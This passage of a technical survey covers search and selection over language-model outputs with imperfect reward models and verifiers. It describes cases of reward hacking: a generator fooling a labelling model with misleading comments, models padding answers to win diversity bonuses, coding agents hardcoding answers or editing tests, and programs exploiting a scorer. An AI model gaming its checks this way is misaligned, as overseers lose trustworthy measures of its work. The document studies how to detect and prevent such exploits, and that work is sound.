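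A comparison has no maximum, so it can still separate two candidates that a classifier rates at nearly 1, which is one plausible reason for the improvement. However, the switch from scores to comparisons also replaced a classifier with a prompted language model, so we can't tell which change mattered more. Continued replacement doesn't prove progress, since a judge could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 and Llama Guard are also both learned models, so they could share errors.

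### ACES

In ACES, by Pourcel and colleagues, the failure was in the descriptor. The system generates Python puzzles that need different combinations of ten programming skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution for a target set of skills, and the system runs the code to confirm that the solution works. A second language model then reads the code and labels the skills it needs. These labels are the descriptor, which determines the puzzle's cell in the archive.

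In a test that started with only three puzzles in the archive, the first model began to put a comment above its code listing complex skills, though the code was often simple and unrelated to them. The labelling model repeated the listed skills instead of analysing the code. Most of the cells filled up as a result, so the archive looked varied when it was not.

The check on the solutions was exact throughout, so these puzzles did have working solutions. But a quality-diversity search can also be wrong about a candidate's position in the grid. An empty cell accepts any candidate that appears to belong there, and it is much easier to place a simple puzzle in one than to write a puzzle that needs five skills.

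Pourcel and colleagues fixed the problem by showing the labelling model the code without its comments, which removes the simplest way to mislead it. A puzzle could still include a recursive function that its solution never uses, and a model that only reads the code might label the puzzle as using recursion. Recording which functions run would catch that case.

### Diversity bonuses in training

Some developers add a variety bonus to the reward when they train a language model. Search at inference time can use the same kinds of bonus, though results from training may not carry over exactly.

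In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned 1 point for a correct answer, plus a bonus for differing from the other seven in wording or formulas. The table shows the results for four versions of the bonus.

| Answers that earn the bonus | Test accuracy | Length of answers |
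|---|---|---|
| All | Fell severely | Grew out of control |
| Wrong answers only | Fell severely | Grew out of control |
| All, with a penalty for length | Stayed poor | Under control |
| Correct answers only | Improved | Under control |

Part of the cause is probably that the training method subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all eight are wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonuses, and the division turns even a tiny difference into a full-strength training signal. So on the hardest problems, the model learns only to vary its attempts. If only correct answers earn the bonus, eight wrong attempts all get zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

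Hu and colleagues rightly add the correct-answer condition as a separate safeguard, because their theorem that the bonus can't change which behaviour is optimal doesn't rule out gaming. By the paper's derivation, the bonus for a finished answer is its diversity multiplied by a discount, so two equally correct answers can earn different rewards. With the condition, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 43.1%, compared with 40.7% for the same training method without a diversity bonus.

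A model can exploit a diversity bonus while still answering correctly. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for variety. It learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text, such as a different problem, which made its answers less alike. Giving the bonus only to correct answers would not necessarily prevent this, because the final answer is still correct.

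The researchers then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the answer and the question. The model began adding text loosely related to the question. This padding disappeared when the researchers replaced the checker, which looked only at the final answer, with a reward model that scored the whole response. So the learned verifier was the better safeguard here, because it scored text that the exact checker ignored.

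The measure of variety can also fail without any padding. When the same team asked models to recommend a city, ordinary training produced Tokyo 97 times out of 100. Rewarding the average distance between answers produced either New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. This flaw is predictable, because the average distance can be higher for two distant clusters than for an even spread. Ten points on a line from 0 to 1 have an average distance of 0.56 if five sit at each end, but only 0.41 if they are evenly spaced. Rewarding the volume that the answers' embeddings span produced 11 cities. The nearest-neighbour distance in novelty search also avoids this flaw, because a point with enough identical neighbours has a novelty of 0.

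On school mathematics problems, the volume measure raised the share solved within ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, while the share solved in one attempt fell from 76.8% to 76.3%. The extra variety was useful only if there was a way to pick the right answer out of the ten.

### A novelty filter for automated research

Novelty can also be an entry requirement instead of a reward. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce unwanted behaviour in small language models. The agents tried many methods in turn and kept improving the ones that scored best on a set of safety benchmarks. A separate audit, Petri, tested the winning methods in longer conversations. The agents in this experiment did not optimise for Petri, and the researchers did not use it to choose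 the winners.

For two kinds of behaviour, the researchers repeated the search with a filter. A language model with web search rated how surprising each proposed method was, and only methods rated above 60 out of 100 went on to training. The agents could revise and resubmit their proposals any number of times.

| | Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, without and with the filter | 39 → 64 | 42 → 66 |
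| Benchmark score with the filter | Higher | About the same |
| Petri audit with the filter | Worse | Much better |

The winning methods were also rated more novel than human researchers' ideas, at 36 and 41. Unlimited resubmission in effect searches for proposals that the rating model scores as surprising, so some of the increase may come from proposals that suit that model.

The benchmark score that guided the search failed to reflect the effect of the unusual method on both sycophancy and power seeking. On sycophancy, the score rose while the audit result got worse, as we would expect if the search had found a weakness in the benchmarks. On power seeking, the benchmarks did not detect a large improvement. Either result could be due to chance, because there was only one filtered search for each behaviour. In the main experiment, which covered ten kinds of behaviour, the breadth of the agents'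 ideas did not correlate with their scores.

### What novelty needs from the verifier

Pure novelty search uses the verifier only to decide when to stop, but a single false acceptance ends the search at a wrong answer. Suppose the search tries 10,000 wrong candidates before it finds a right one. If the verifier accepts 1 in 1,000 wrong candidates, it is almost certain to accept one before the search reaches the right answer. To keep the chance of that to 1%, the false acceptance rate has to be about 1 in a million. The maze simulator and Lean meet that standard. A reward model is very unlikely to, and its accuracy on ordinary answers can't show whether it does, because novelty search depends on its false acceptance rate for unusual answers.

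In MAP-Elites, the verifier only has to rank candidates correctly within a cell, so overrating everything in that cell by the same amount does no harm as long as nobody compares scores between cells. But the search also needs a descriptor that candidates can't falsify. For code, the designer can measure what a program does when it runs. For an essay, a model has to read the text to assign the descriptor, and the designer should at least remove anything the generator has written about its own work first.

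Any validity test should cover the whole output and run before novelty is rewarded. The schedule with 3 of 300 transactions would have been very novel, and a grid with a cell for short schedules would have kept it. Counting its transactions first would have ruled it out.

If a reward model is the only verifier, it is safer to use novelty to find candidates for people to judge. A grid of 100 cells has at most 100 elites to check, even if the search produced a million candidates. Checking the elites also covers unusual cells, which a random sample of the model's answers would mostly miss. But in some cells, a false elite may already have displaced every good candidate by the time the search ends, so people have to do some of the checking while it is still running.

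## Checking candidates against the true objective during search

Engineers who search with surrogates have long checked candidates this way, and they call it evolution control. Each true evaluation corrects one candidate's score and gives the surrogate a new training point in the region now being searched.

### Evolution control step by step

The individual-based form checks a few candidates in every generation:

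1. The parents produce children, and the surrogate scores all of them.
2. The program evaluates a few children with the true function. The best strategy picks those with the highest surrogate scores, and the random strategy picks any.
3. The true values replace the surrogate's scores for those children.
4. The program refits the surrogate with the new values included, then rescores the other children.
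5. The children with the best current scores become the next parents.

The generation-based form evaluates every candidate with the true objective in some generations and none in the others, which suits a network of computers that can run many evaluations at once. Jin and Sendhoff recommend using the true objective in more than half of the generations if the surrogate has false optima.

Adaptive control changes that share as the search goes on. At the end of a cycle of, say, ten generations, the program computes the surrogate's typical error E on the candidates it has just checked. The number of fully checked generations in the next cycle is then

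η = η_min + (E / E_max) · (η_max − η_min), rounded down,

where E_max is the largest error the designer will tolerate. If η can range from 1 to 9, an error of half the maximum gives 5. The minimum is usually 1, because with no checks at all the program could not measure E.

Rare checks come too late to stop an exploit from spreading. Jin and Sendhoff describe an earlier system that checked only the best candidate against the true objective, once every 50 generations, and retrained its neural network each time. On complex landscapes, the network still misled the search. An exploit can take over a population of 100 in nine generations, long before the next check.

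### Twenty answers and two checks

A hypothetical search has a population of 20 answers and a budget of two true evaluations per generation. The surrogate scores 19 of the answers correctly, between 0.40 and 0.60. The other is an exploit with a surrogate score of 0.95 and a true value of 0.10. Selection uses tournaments of two, and children are copies of their parents.

With no check, the exploit has about 2 copies after one round of selection, then about 4, 7, 11, 16 and 19 after the next five. The search returns an answer worth 0.10.

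The best strategy checks the exploit and the best honest answer first. The exploit's score falls to 0.10, which puts it last. It can now win a tournament only if it is drawn against itself, so its expected number of copies in the next generation is 0.05. The search converges on the answer worth 0.60.

Two random checks usually miss the exploit until it has spread:

| Generation | Copies of the exploit if no check has found it | Chance that a random check has found it by now |
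|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 4 | 54% |
| 4 | 7 | 81% |
| 5 | 11 | 96% |

The best strategy works because it checks the candidates that selection is about to copy. These are also the candidates the surrogate is most likely to have overrated, because of the winner's curse. However, it never checks a good answer that the surrogate ranks low. Jin and Rasheed list strategies that can reach such answers, including checking the candidates with the most uncertain scores and one representative from each cluster of similar candidates.

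Refitting the surrogate matters when the same exploit keeps reappearing. If each child has a 5% chance of acquiring it by mutation, an average of one child per generation does, which uses up one of the two checks. In about one generation in 13, three or more children acquire it, so at least one goes unchecked. If the refitted surrogate no longer rewards the feature these children share, both checks are available for other candidates.

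### Results with surrogates

Jin and Sendhoff tested individual-based control on the 12-variable Ackley function, where a search using only the network had converged to a false minimum. With random checks, the search did not converge correctly until it checked at least nine of the 12 children in each generation. Under the best strategy, five checks were enough to bring the best reported score close to its true value, and more than seven led the search to a near-optimal point. Refitting the network during the search cut these numbers to two and about six. So a search needs more checks to find a good solution than to avoid overstating its result.

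Checking half of all candidates limits how much computing time a search can save. In a turbine-blade design, Jin and Sendhoff's adaptive search called the airflow simulator 874 times over 185 generations. A search that simulated every candidate achieved about the same pressure loss with the same number of calls. The adaptive search had converged by about generation 120, so Jin and Sendhoff estimated that it saved just over 30% of the computing time.

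Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, compared four strategies over 20 runs, each with 1,200 true evaluations. Their best strategy checked six of 12 children, and an unchecked child with a high estimate could still become a parent. A second strategy, pre-selection, produced 24 children and checked the 12 with the best estimates, and only those 12 could become parents. The other two strategies grouped similar children into clusters and checked one from each.

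On a simple bowl-shaped function, every strategy except the "best strategy" clearly improved on a search with no surrogate. On the Ackley function, pre-selection beat the plain search almost every time, while results for the other strategies varied widely from run to run. None of the strategies helped significantly on the Rosenbrock function when the network had a fixed structure. Gräning and colleagues conclude that pre-selection is the most stable of the four. This is likely because a bad estimate in pre-selection can waste a true evaluation but can't make an unchecked candidate a parent.

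Pre-selection needs many checks, though. With two checks for 20 answers, only two answers could become parents, and the population would lose its variety almost as fast as it did when the exploit spread.

The number of children produced before pre-selection determines how much the search relies on the surrogate. In *Evolution Strategies with Controlled Model Assistance*, Ulmer, Streichert and Zell adjust this number by testing whether the surrogate selects better than chance. In each generation, their program has true values for 35 children and compares the five the surrogate would have chosen with the five that are truly best. Choosing the i-th best child earns 35 − i points, so a perfect selection scores 160 and a random one scores about 23 on average. The program produces more children in the next generation if the surrogate scores above the random score, and fewer if it scores below.

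When Ulmer and colleagues switched noise on and off during a run, the program relied less on the surrogate in the noisy periods. Jin and Rasheed call these results impressive, but add that a later attempt by Gräning was less successful. The same test would work for a reward model, using a few dozen answers that people have judged. The test covers only answers the reward model has already selected, so it can't detect good ones the model rejected.

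### True evaluations for language-model outputs

For text and programs, the resource-intensive evaluation can be a person's judgement, a hidden test suite, a proof checker such as Lean, or a slower, more thorough model used as a judge. Only the proof checker is exact, and it needs a formal proof. The others are closer to the true objective than the score that guides the search, but each can be wrong.

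The best strategy, checking candidates against the true objective, transfers easily to searching model outputs. Oved and colleagues applied it in their audit after the search had ended, rerunning only the record-setting programs. If the same checks had run during the search, the exploits would not have become parents.

Refitting is harder to transfer to reward models. The network in Gräning and colleagues' experiments had four hidden nodes and learned from the latest 50 evaluations, so a few new values could change it substantially. Reward models are far larger, and the ones Gao and colleagues trained needed thousands of comparisons to do much better than chance. Two human judgements per generation can correct two scores but will barely change the reward model. A judge that works from a written prompt is easier to update, because the developer can add a description of each exploit to the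 prompt.

### Generate, rank, verify

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) works out how to divide a budget between new samples and resource-intensive checks. Generating and scoring an answer uses one amount of the budget, and verifying it uses another. The search stops when an answer passes verification.

If the developer knew how likely an answer with each score was to pass, the policy that used the fewest resources would be to verify only answers above a fixed probability of passing. Suppose generating an answer uses 1 unit of resources and checking it uses 10. One answer in ten scores high, and half of those are correct, compared with 1% of the rest. Verifying only the high scorers takes an average of 20 answers and two checks to find a correct one, or 40 units in total. Verifying everything takes about 17 answers and 17 checks, or about 186 units.

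In practice these probabilities are unknown and differ between prompts, so the paper's algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it generates new answers, adds them to a pool, verifies the highest-scoring ones and removes those that fail. The search ends after a round or two for an easy prompt, while a hard one gets more samples and checks.

Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP takes at most 154 times as much effort as the ideal policy on average, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. This guarantee is weak when checks take fairly little effort. Any policy needs enough samples to include a correct answer, so if a check takes ten times as much effort as a sample, verifying every sample takes at most 11 times as much effort as the ideal policy. ADAP's bound is lower only when a check takes more than 153 times as much effort as a sample,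 as a human judgement might.

The experiments are more encouraging. They used 27 competition mathematics problems and 83 programming problems, excluding any for which no sample was correct, and counted one check as equal to ten samples. ADAP solved all the problems, with about three times (mathematics) and four times (programming) the effort of choosing the smallest budget for each problem in hindsight. With the same average effort as ADAP, the best fixed numbers of samples and checks succeeded in 74% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials.

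Exploits at the top of the ranking violate the assumption behind the guarantee. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that without some assumption about how scores relate to correctness, any method can be forced to spend at least *r*/4 times the ideal cost, where *r* is the price of a check divided by the price of a sample. If a person does the checking and each judgement costs as much as 1,000 samples, that is at least 250 times the ideal cost. But as long as the verifier is exact, exploits only waste checks, because ADAP returns only answers that have passed.

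With an imperfect verifier, ADAP would be as vulnerable to a single false acceptance as novelty search is. On the mathematics problems, it made about 155 checks on average, which was safe because it compared each answer with the known solution. If the verifier accepted 1% of wrong answers, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of 154 wrong answers would pass.

### Barring flagged programs from becoming parents

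*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that evolves programs and uses a language model to check them. After each program is scored, a second agent reads it and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

The test task was to pack 26 circles into a square and maximise the sum of their radii, for which AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs in two settings, and in one of them the writing agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The second agent flagged about 8% of the programs written without the database and 17% of those written with it. Without the check, the highest recorded score was more than 10 billion. With the check, the highest scores were 2.63599 without the database and 2.63110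 with it.

Ishibashi and colleagues' results don't show that the check improved the search, although they conclude that it did. With the impossible scores removed, the unchecked searches had also found valid packings that scored 2.63599 in both settings. The check used part of the token budget, which reduced the number of programs by about a quarter. With a smaller model, the check flagged nothing, and the best scores were slightly lower than without it. Each setting had only two runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

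The unchecked searches probably survived their exploits because the population had five islands and 30% of parents came from the lower-scoring four-fifths of programs. The exploits were also easy to discard afterwards, since no valid packing can score above 3. Few tasks have such a limit, and without one, a check during the search may be the only thing that prevents it from returning an exploit.

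### Hidden tests compared with model judges

Vesper's developers counted the flagged programs but did not measure how often the flags were right. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured this for several detectors in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 154 hard programming problems, in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. People then reviewed the submissions that any detector flagged.

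| Detector | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 4 of 14 flagged programs were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case | Three programs that used shortcuts and still passed every test |
| Edits to test files | An agent that deleted the test file after solving the problem correctly | Hardcoded answers, which leave the test files unchanged |
| GPT-5 as a judge, clear problems | 1 | None found |
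| GPT-5 as a judge, ambiguous problems | 2 | 2 |

The judge did best, and two older models made no known errors on the clear problems. The hidden tests missed the shortcuts because they came from the same test suites as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Gabor and colleagues suggest running the hidden tests first anyway, because they take little compute and would reduce the number of calls to a judge.

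Only 12 of the 308 submissions used to test the judges were real cases, and people did not review every unflagged submission, so the miss rates are uncertain. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which judges did much worse on changes to large code bases than on contest problems.

The tests for the nine ambiguous problems rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's agent hardcoded answers on four of the nine, compared with one of the 145 clear problems. A search that uses faulty tests as its true objective can reject valid programs and accept hardcoded ones.

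### Checkers with the same blind spots

For some tasks, evaluating candidates against the true objective during a search is impractical. Whether career advice was good may depend on events years later, and a person's rating today is another proxy. The developer can then only check one imperfect score against another.

How much such a check helps depends on whether the judge and the reward model make the same mistakes. Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of wrong answers, and the judge accepts 80% of those but only 5% of wrong answers overall. A test on random answers would show only the 5% error rate. But the best strategy sends the judge mostly overrated answers, and the judge would accept 80% of them. Developers should therefore measure a judge's error rate on the answers that the search submits.

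A judge from a different model family may help, but only if it makes different errors. Combining different kinds of evidence is more promising. In EvilGenie, a judge reading the code could see the shortcuts that passed every hidden test, and running a program can reveal crashes that a judge missed.

### Checks that the search can learn to pass

Every result that influences selection gives the search information about the checker. If a checker misses one exploit in six at random, a search that produces 26 exploits will get at least one past it 99% of the time. That exploit can then become a parent, and its children are likely to pass for the same reason. Refitting the scorer to the checker's wrong results makes this worse, because it trains the scorer to make the same mistake.

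A hidden test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if no program exploits it. Suppose 20 equally good programs, each able to solve half of all possible tasks, are compared on 160 hidden tasks. If their successes are independent, the top scorer will solve about 57% by luck. Choosing it does no harm, but the developer will overestimate its success rate by about 7 points, and a search that keeps making such comparisons will increasingly select programs that were lucky.

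The usual precaution is to keep a second set of tasks that the search never uses. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models rewrote the code that manages another model's prompts and tools. They could test their changes on 160 visible tasks for up to 20 rounds, and the researchers then froze the code and ran it once on 448 other tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average on the visible tasks during its run, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first on the hidden ones, by 46.3 to 45.8. A gap of half a point between single runs may be chance. The paper also reports that models often found good designs early and then made harmful changes.

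The second set stays reliable only while its results don't affect the search. A developer who repeats the whole process 20 times and keeps the run that scores best on this hidden set is using it for selection. The developer can then collect fresh tasks, or write new tests as the search finds outputs that pass the old ones without solving the task.

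## Averaging, ensembles and pessimistic scores

True evaluations are expensive, and a search can overfit to them. A developer who can't afford more of them can still change how the search uses the scores it has. Evolutionary computation has many tools for uncertain scores, but most are designed for random noise, and a frozen reward model repeats the same error each time it scores the same output.

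### Repeated grading, larger populations and thresholds

Averaging several evaluations of a candidate reduces noise but multiplies the computation, so researchers have looked for ways to use the extra evaluations where they help most. Jin and Branke describe proposals to evaluate candidates more often in later generations, or when their scores vary widely. Another method keeps evaluating the entrants in a tournament only until it is clear which is better.

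These methods help with a judge model whose grades differ from run to run, but not with a standard reward model.

Even with a judge, repeated grading helps only up to a point, because averaging reduces the judge's random errors but leaves its consistent errors in place. Suppose again that we use best-of-100, and that true values, consistent errors and random errors each have a standard deviation of 1. With one grade per answer, the winner's true value averages 1.45. With four grades per answer, it averages 1.67. That average can't exceed 1.77, however many grades each answer gets.

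A larger population also reduces the effect of noise, because it contains many similar candidates whose lucky and unlucky scores tend to cancel out. Jin and Branke report conflicting results on whether this works better than repeated evaluation. Larger populations did better in one study of genetic algorithms, while repeated evaluation mostly did better in studies of evolution strategies on a simple bowl-shaped function. A larger population doesn't help with a reward model's fixed errors, because similar answers tend to share them.

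An acceptance threshold is simpler. A child replaces its parent only if it scores higher by a set margin. Suppose a judge's grades have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives the chance that a rewrite replaces its parent under three rules.

| Rule | Rewrite no better than its parent | Rewrite better by 0.2 | Rewrite no better, but consistently overrated by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
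| One grade each, any gain | 50% | 76% | 96% |
| One grade each, gain of at least 0.4 | 8% | 24% | 64% |
| Average of 16 grades each, gain of at least 0.1 | 8% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

The threshold alone keeps out most of the lucky rewrites, but it also rejects three quarters of the real improvements. Averaging allows a lower threshold, which lets most real improvements through. Neither stops the exploit, because its higher score doesn't come from noise. Averaging also removes the small chance that noise would have kept the exploit out.

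### Averaging over neighbours and rephrasings

A search can also average a candidate's score with those of its neighbours. Jin and Branke describe a version that reuses the scores of similar candidates from earlier generations, so it needs no new evaluations. They note that this kind of averaging assumes a locally smooth landscape and similar noise throughout the neighbourhood.

Neighbourhood averaging can reduce some systematic errors as well as noise. If a surrogate overrates one design but scores the designs around it correctly, averaging lowers the false peak. A broad false peak remains, because the surrogate overrates the neighbours too.

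For text, the closest equivalent is to average the scores of several rephrasings of an answer. Suppose an answer with a true value of 0.5 scores 0.9 because it contains a phrase that the reward model overrates, while another answer is correctly scored at 0.6. If only one of five rephrasings of the first answer keeps the phrase, their average score is 0.58, and the second answer ranks higher. But averaging doesn't help if the reward model overrates a confident false claim, because every faithful rephrasing will repeat the claim and score 0.9.

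The rephrasings also have to keep the meaning. A language model that rephrases a faulty derivation may correct the fault. The average score would then partly reflect a better answer than the one the search returns.

The nearest test comes from robotics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that score a robot's progress on a task described in words. It rephrased the instruction, kept the robot's actions the same, and averaged the scores. Averaging only partly removed the inconsistencies and needed several model calls per score. Training the reward model to give similar scores for different phrasings worked better, making scores more consistent and more accurate with no extra calls during use. The test changed the wording of the task rather than the answer, so it doesn't show how well averaging over rephrased answers would remove exploits.

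A developer can at least check beforehand how much a reward model depends on wording. *reWordBench* (2025) provides 28 ways to transform the model's inputs for this purpose, including paraphrase.

### Ensembles of surrogates and reward models

Engineers who can't evaluate new designs during a search sometimes train many surrogate models beforehand and combine the predictions of a small, varied group. The search program can change the group as it moves to new regions. Unlike repeated queries to one model, an ensemble reduces systematic error, but only the part that differs between its members.

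If each of k models has an error variance v, and any two models' errors have a correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

In the first best-of-100 example, with no random noise, the winner picked by a single model had a true value of 1.77. Averaging the scores of four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 raises this to 1.97, and adding more such models cannot raise it above 2.05. Averaging four models with independent errors would raise it to 2.24.

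*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, describes three ways to combine reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models' scores. The last two are pessimistic, meaning they lower a candidate's score when it is uncertain. The table applies all three to invented scores from five models, with the variance multiplied by 0.2.

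| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Exploit of one model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Better but unusual answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0.8 | 1.76 | 0.8 | 1.71 |

Between the first two answers, the mean picks the exploit, because one model's large error outweighs four accurate scores. The other rules reject the exploit, but using the lowest score also rejects the unusual answer, which is the best of the three, because one model underrates it.

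None of the rules helps if all five models give the exploit a 4, because there is no disagreement to detect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) showed that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) notes that Eisenstein and colleagues also found ensembles more effective when each member was pretrained from scratch with its own random seed. That makes sense, because models that start from the same pretrained network are likely to share its blind spots.

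Pretraining each model separately takes a great deal of compute. *Scalable Ensembling* instead gives one shared network several small output layers, each producing its own score, and uses the lowest. This takes far less compute, but if the shared network's output doesn't change when a plus sign becomes a minus, none of the scores will change either. Duan and colleagues use a single model in which the features of an answer and their weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, which makes it possible to estimate how uncertain the score is.

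All these models still learn from raters' choices, so they will agree on any mistake that the raters make consistently.

### Conservative objective models

An ensemble detects uncertain scores during the search. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a single surrogate so that it is less likely to overrate the designs a search will reach. The method targets systematic error and uses no new true evaluations:

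1. Take a design from the data and improve its predicted score in 50 small steps, each in the direction in which the surrogate's prediction rises fastest.
2. Train the surrogate to lower its prediction for the resulting design, raise its predictions for designs in the data, and still fit the measured values.
3. Repeat until training ends. Then start from the best design in the data, take 50 steps in the same way, and return the result.

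In symbols, training minimises

½ · avg_data (f(x) − y)² + α · [avg_search f(x) − avg_data f(x)],

where f is the surrogate, y is a measured value, and the averages run over the data and over the designs that the 50 steps produce. If α is too small, the surrogate can still overrate new designs. If α is too large, the search never leaves the data. Trabucco and colleagues avoid setting α by hand. They limit how far the average prediction for the new designs can exceed that for the data, and the training procedure adjusts α to match.

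The method did best on four of seven tasks, which included designing proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials. Overall, it beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16. The proof that it doesn't overrate designs depends on several assumptions and covers only designs close to the data.

A developer could run a search from answers in the training data, then train the reward model to give lower scores to the answers the search finds. Evolution control also retrains on what the search finds, but it uses measured values. This method doesn't measure how good the answers are, so it lowers the scores of real improvements as well as exploits.

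### Caution

Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts a penalty from each score. The adjusted score is

S(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and S the reward model's score. T is a list of numbers from inside the reward model, taken after its first ten layers. P is a second, smaller network that tries to predict those numbers.

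P learns only from typical answers, which the language model writes to a set of training prompts, so no one has to label them. P then predicts T well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones, so its error measures how unusual an answer is. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning reward this kind of error as a sign of novelty, much as novelty search rewards new behaviour, whereas caution penalises it.

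The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write the answers and OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, to score them. Both are small, and OASST dates from 2023. P was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks test whether the penalty works on new tasks. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) |
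|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by about 3 points. On the harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better alone than combined with scores from the OASST reward model, so the program did best by choosing the most typical answer.

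Part of the gain probably comes from lowering the rank of answers in the wrong format. The prompts required the final answer in a set format, and Yu and colleagues report that many high-scoring answers did not follow it. In one example, a long, wrong answer lacked the required final line, but the reward model ranked it first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th. A program could have checked for that line.

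The low scores on MATH-500 suggest the same thing. No method scored above 13.6%, while in Puri and colleagues' tests a smaller model from the same family solved 26.8% with one answer per problem. Many of the selected answers may have been in the wrong format or cut off at the 1,024-token limit.

The penalty worked less well when P had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own features. Accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at its best setting. Larger versions of P had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but also gave lower accuracy, because they learned to predict the features of unusual answers too.

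### Limiting how far selection shifts the answers

Unlike caution, which involves examining each answer, some methods limit how much selection can raise any answer's probability, whatever the answer contains. The simplest is soft best-of-N, which draws one of N samples at random with probability proportional to exp(S/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes λ as a temperature, and lowering it towards zero recovers ordinary best-of-N. (Khalaf and colleagues use λ for the inverse of this temperature, so a large λ in their paper means strong selection.) Soft best-of-N applies this rule once, to finished answers, while particle filtering applies it at every step.

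InferenceTimePessimism, from Huang and colleagues, gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (S − c)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution. The program chooses the cutoff c so that the weights of the N samples average 1. It then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts.

Both rules approximately maximise the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the model's usual answers. The penalty is the KL divergence for soft best-of-N and the chi-squared divergence for InferenceTimePessimism. The chi-squared penalty grows much faster when rare answers become common.

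Suppose again that 1% of a model's answers are exploits that score 1, and the rest score 0.5. Best-of-1,000 almost always returns an exploit. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a large N, soft best-of-N returns an exploit 60% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism returns one only 6% of the time, however large N becomes.

The best value of β depends on two quantities that the developer rarely knows. One is ε², the reward model's average squared error. The other is coverage, C, which is 1/p if the ideal is a single answer that the model writes with probability p. Up to a constant factor, Huang and colleagues prove that the method falls short of the ideal by no more than

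√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

If C is 100 and ε² is 0.0001, the best β is 0.001, and each term is 0.1. A β ten times larger or smaller raises one of the terms to 1. Scores only range from 0 to 1, so the guarantee then rules nothing out.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of pessimism depended on the reward model. When Phi-3-Mini answered GSM8K problems and OASST scored the answers, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With ARMO-RM, a larger and better reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers used the best β they found but did not tune N for best-of-N.

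Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune sets the strength of selection by calibration. It needs a set of answers with both a proxy score and a true value, converts the proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1, and finds the setting at which stronger selection stops raising true value. For soft best-of-N, this is the point where, among the answers the rule selects, a higher rank no longer goes with a higher true value. For best-of-N, it solves

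∫₀¹ U(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0,

where U(u) is the true value at rank u. In the earlier example with exploits in the top 0.1% of scores, the solution is N = 31.

The calibration set has to include some of those rare exploits, or HedgeTune will have no basis for limiting N. The method worked well in Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, where a larger reward model supplied true values for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the proxy was misleading at every selection strength, the best setting was to choose an answer at random.

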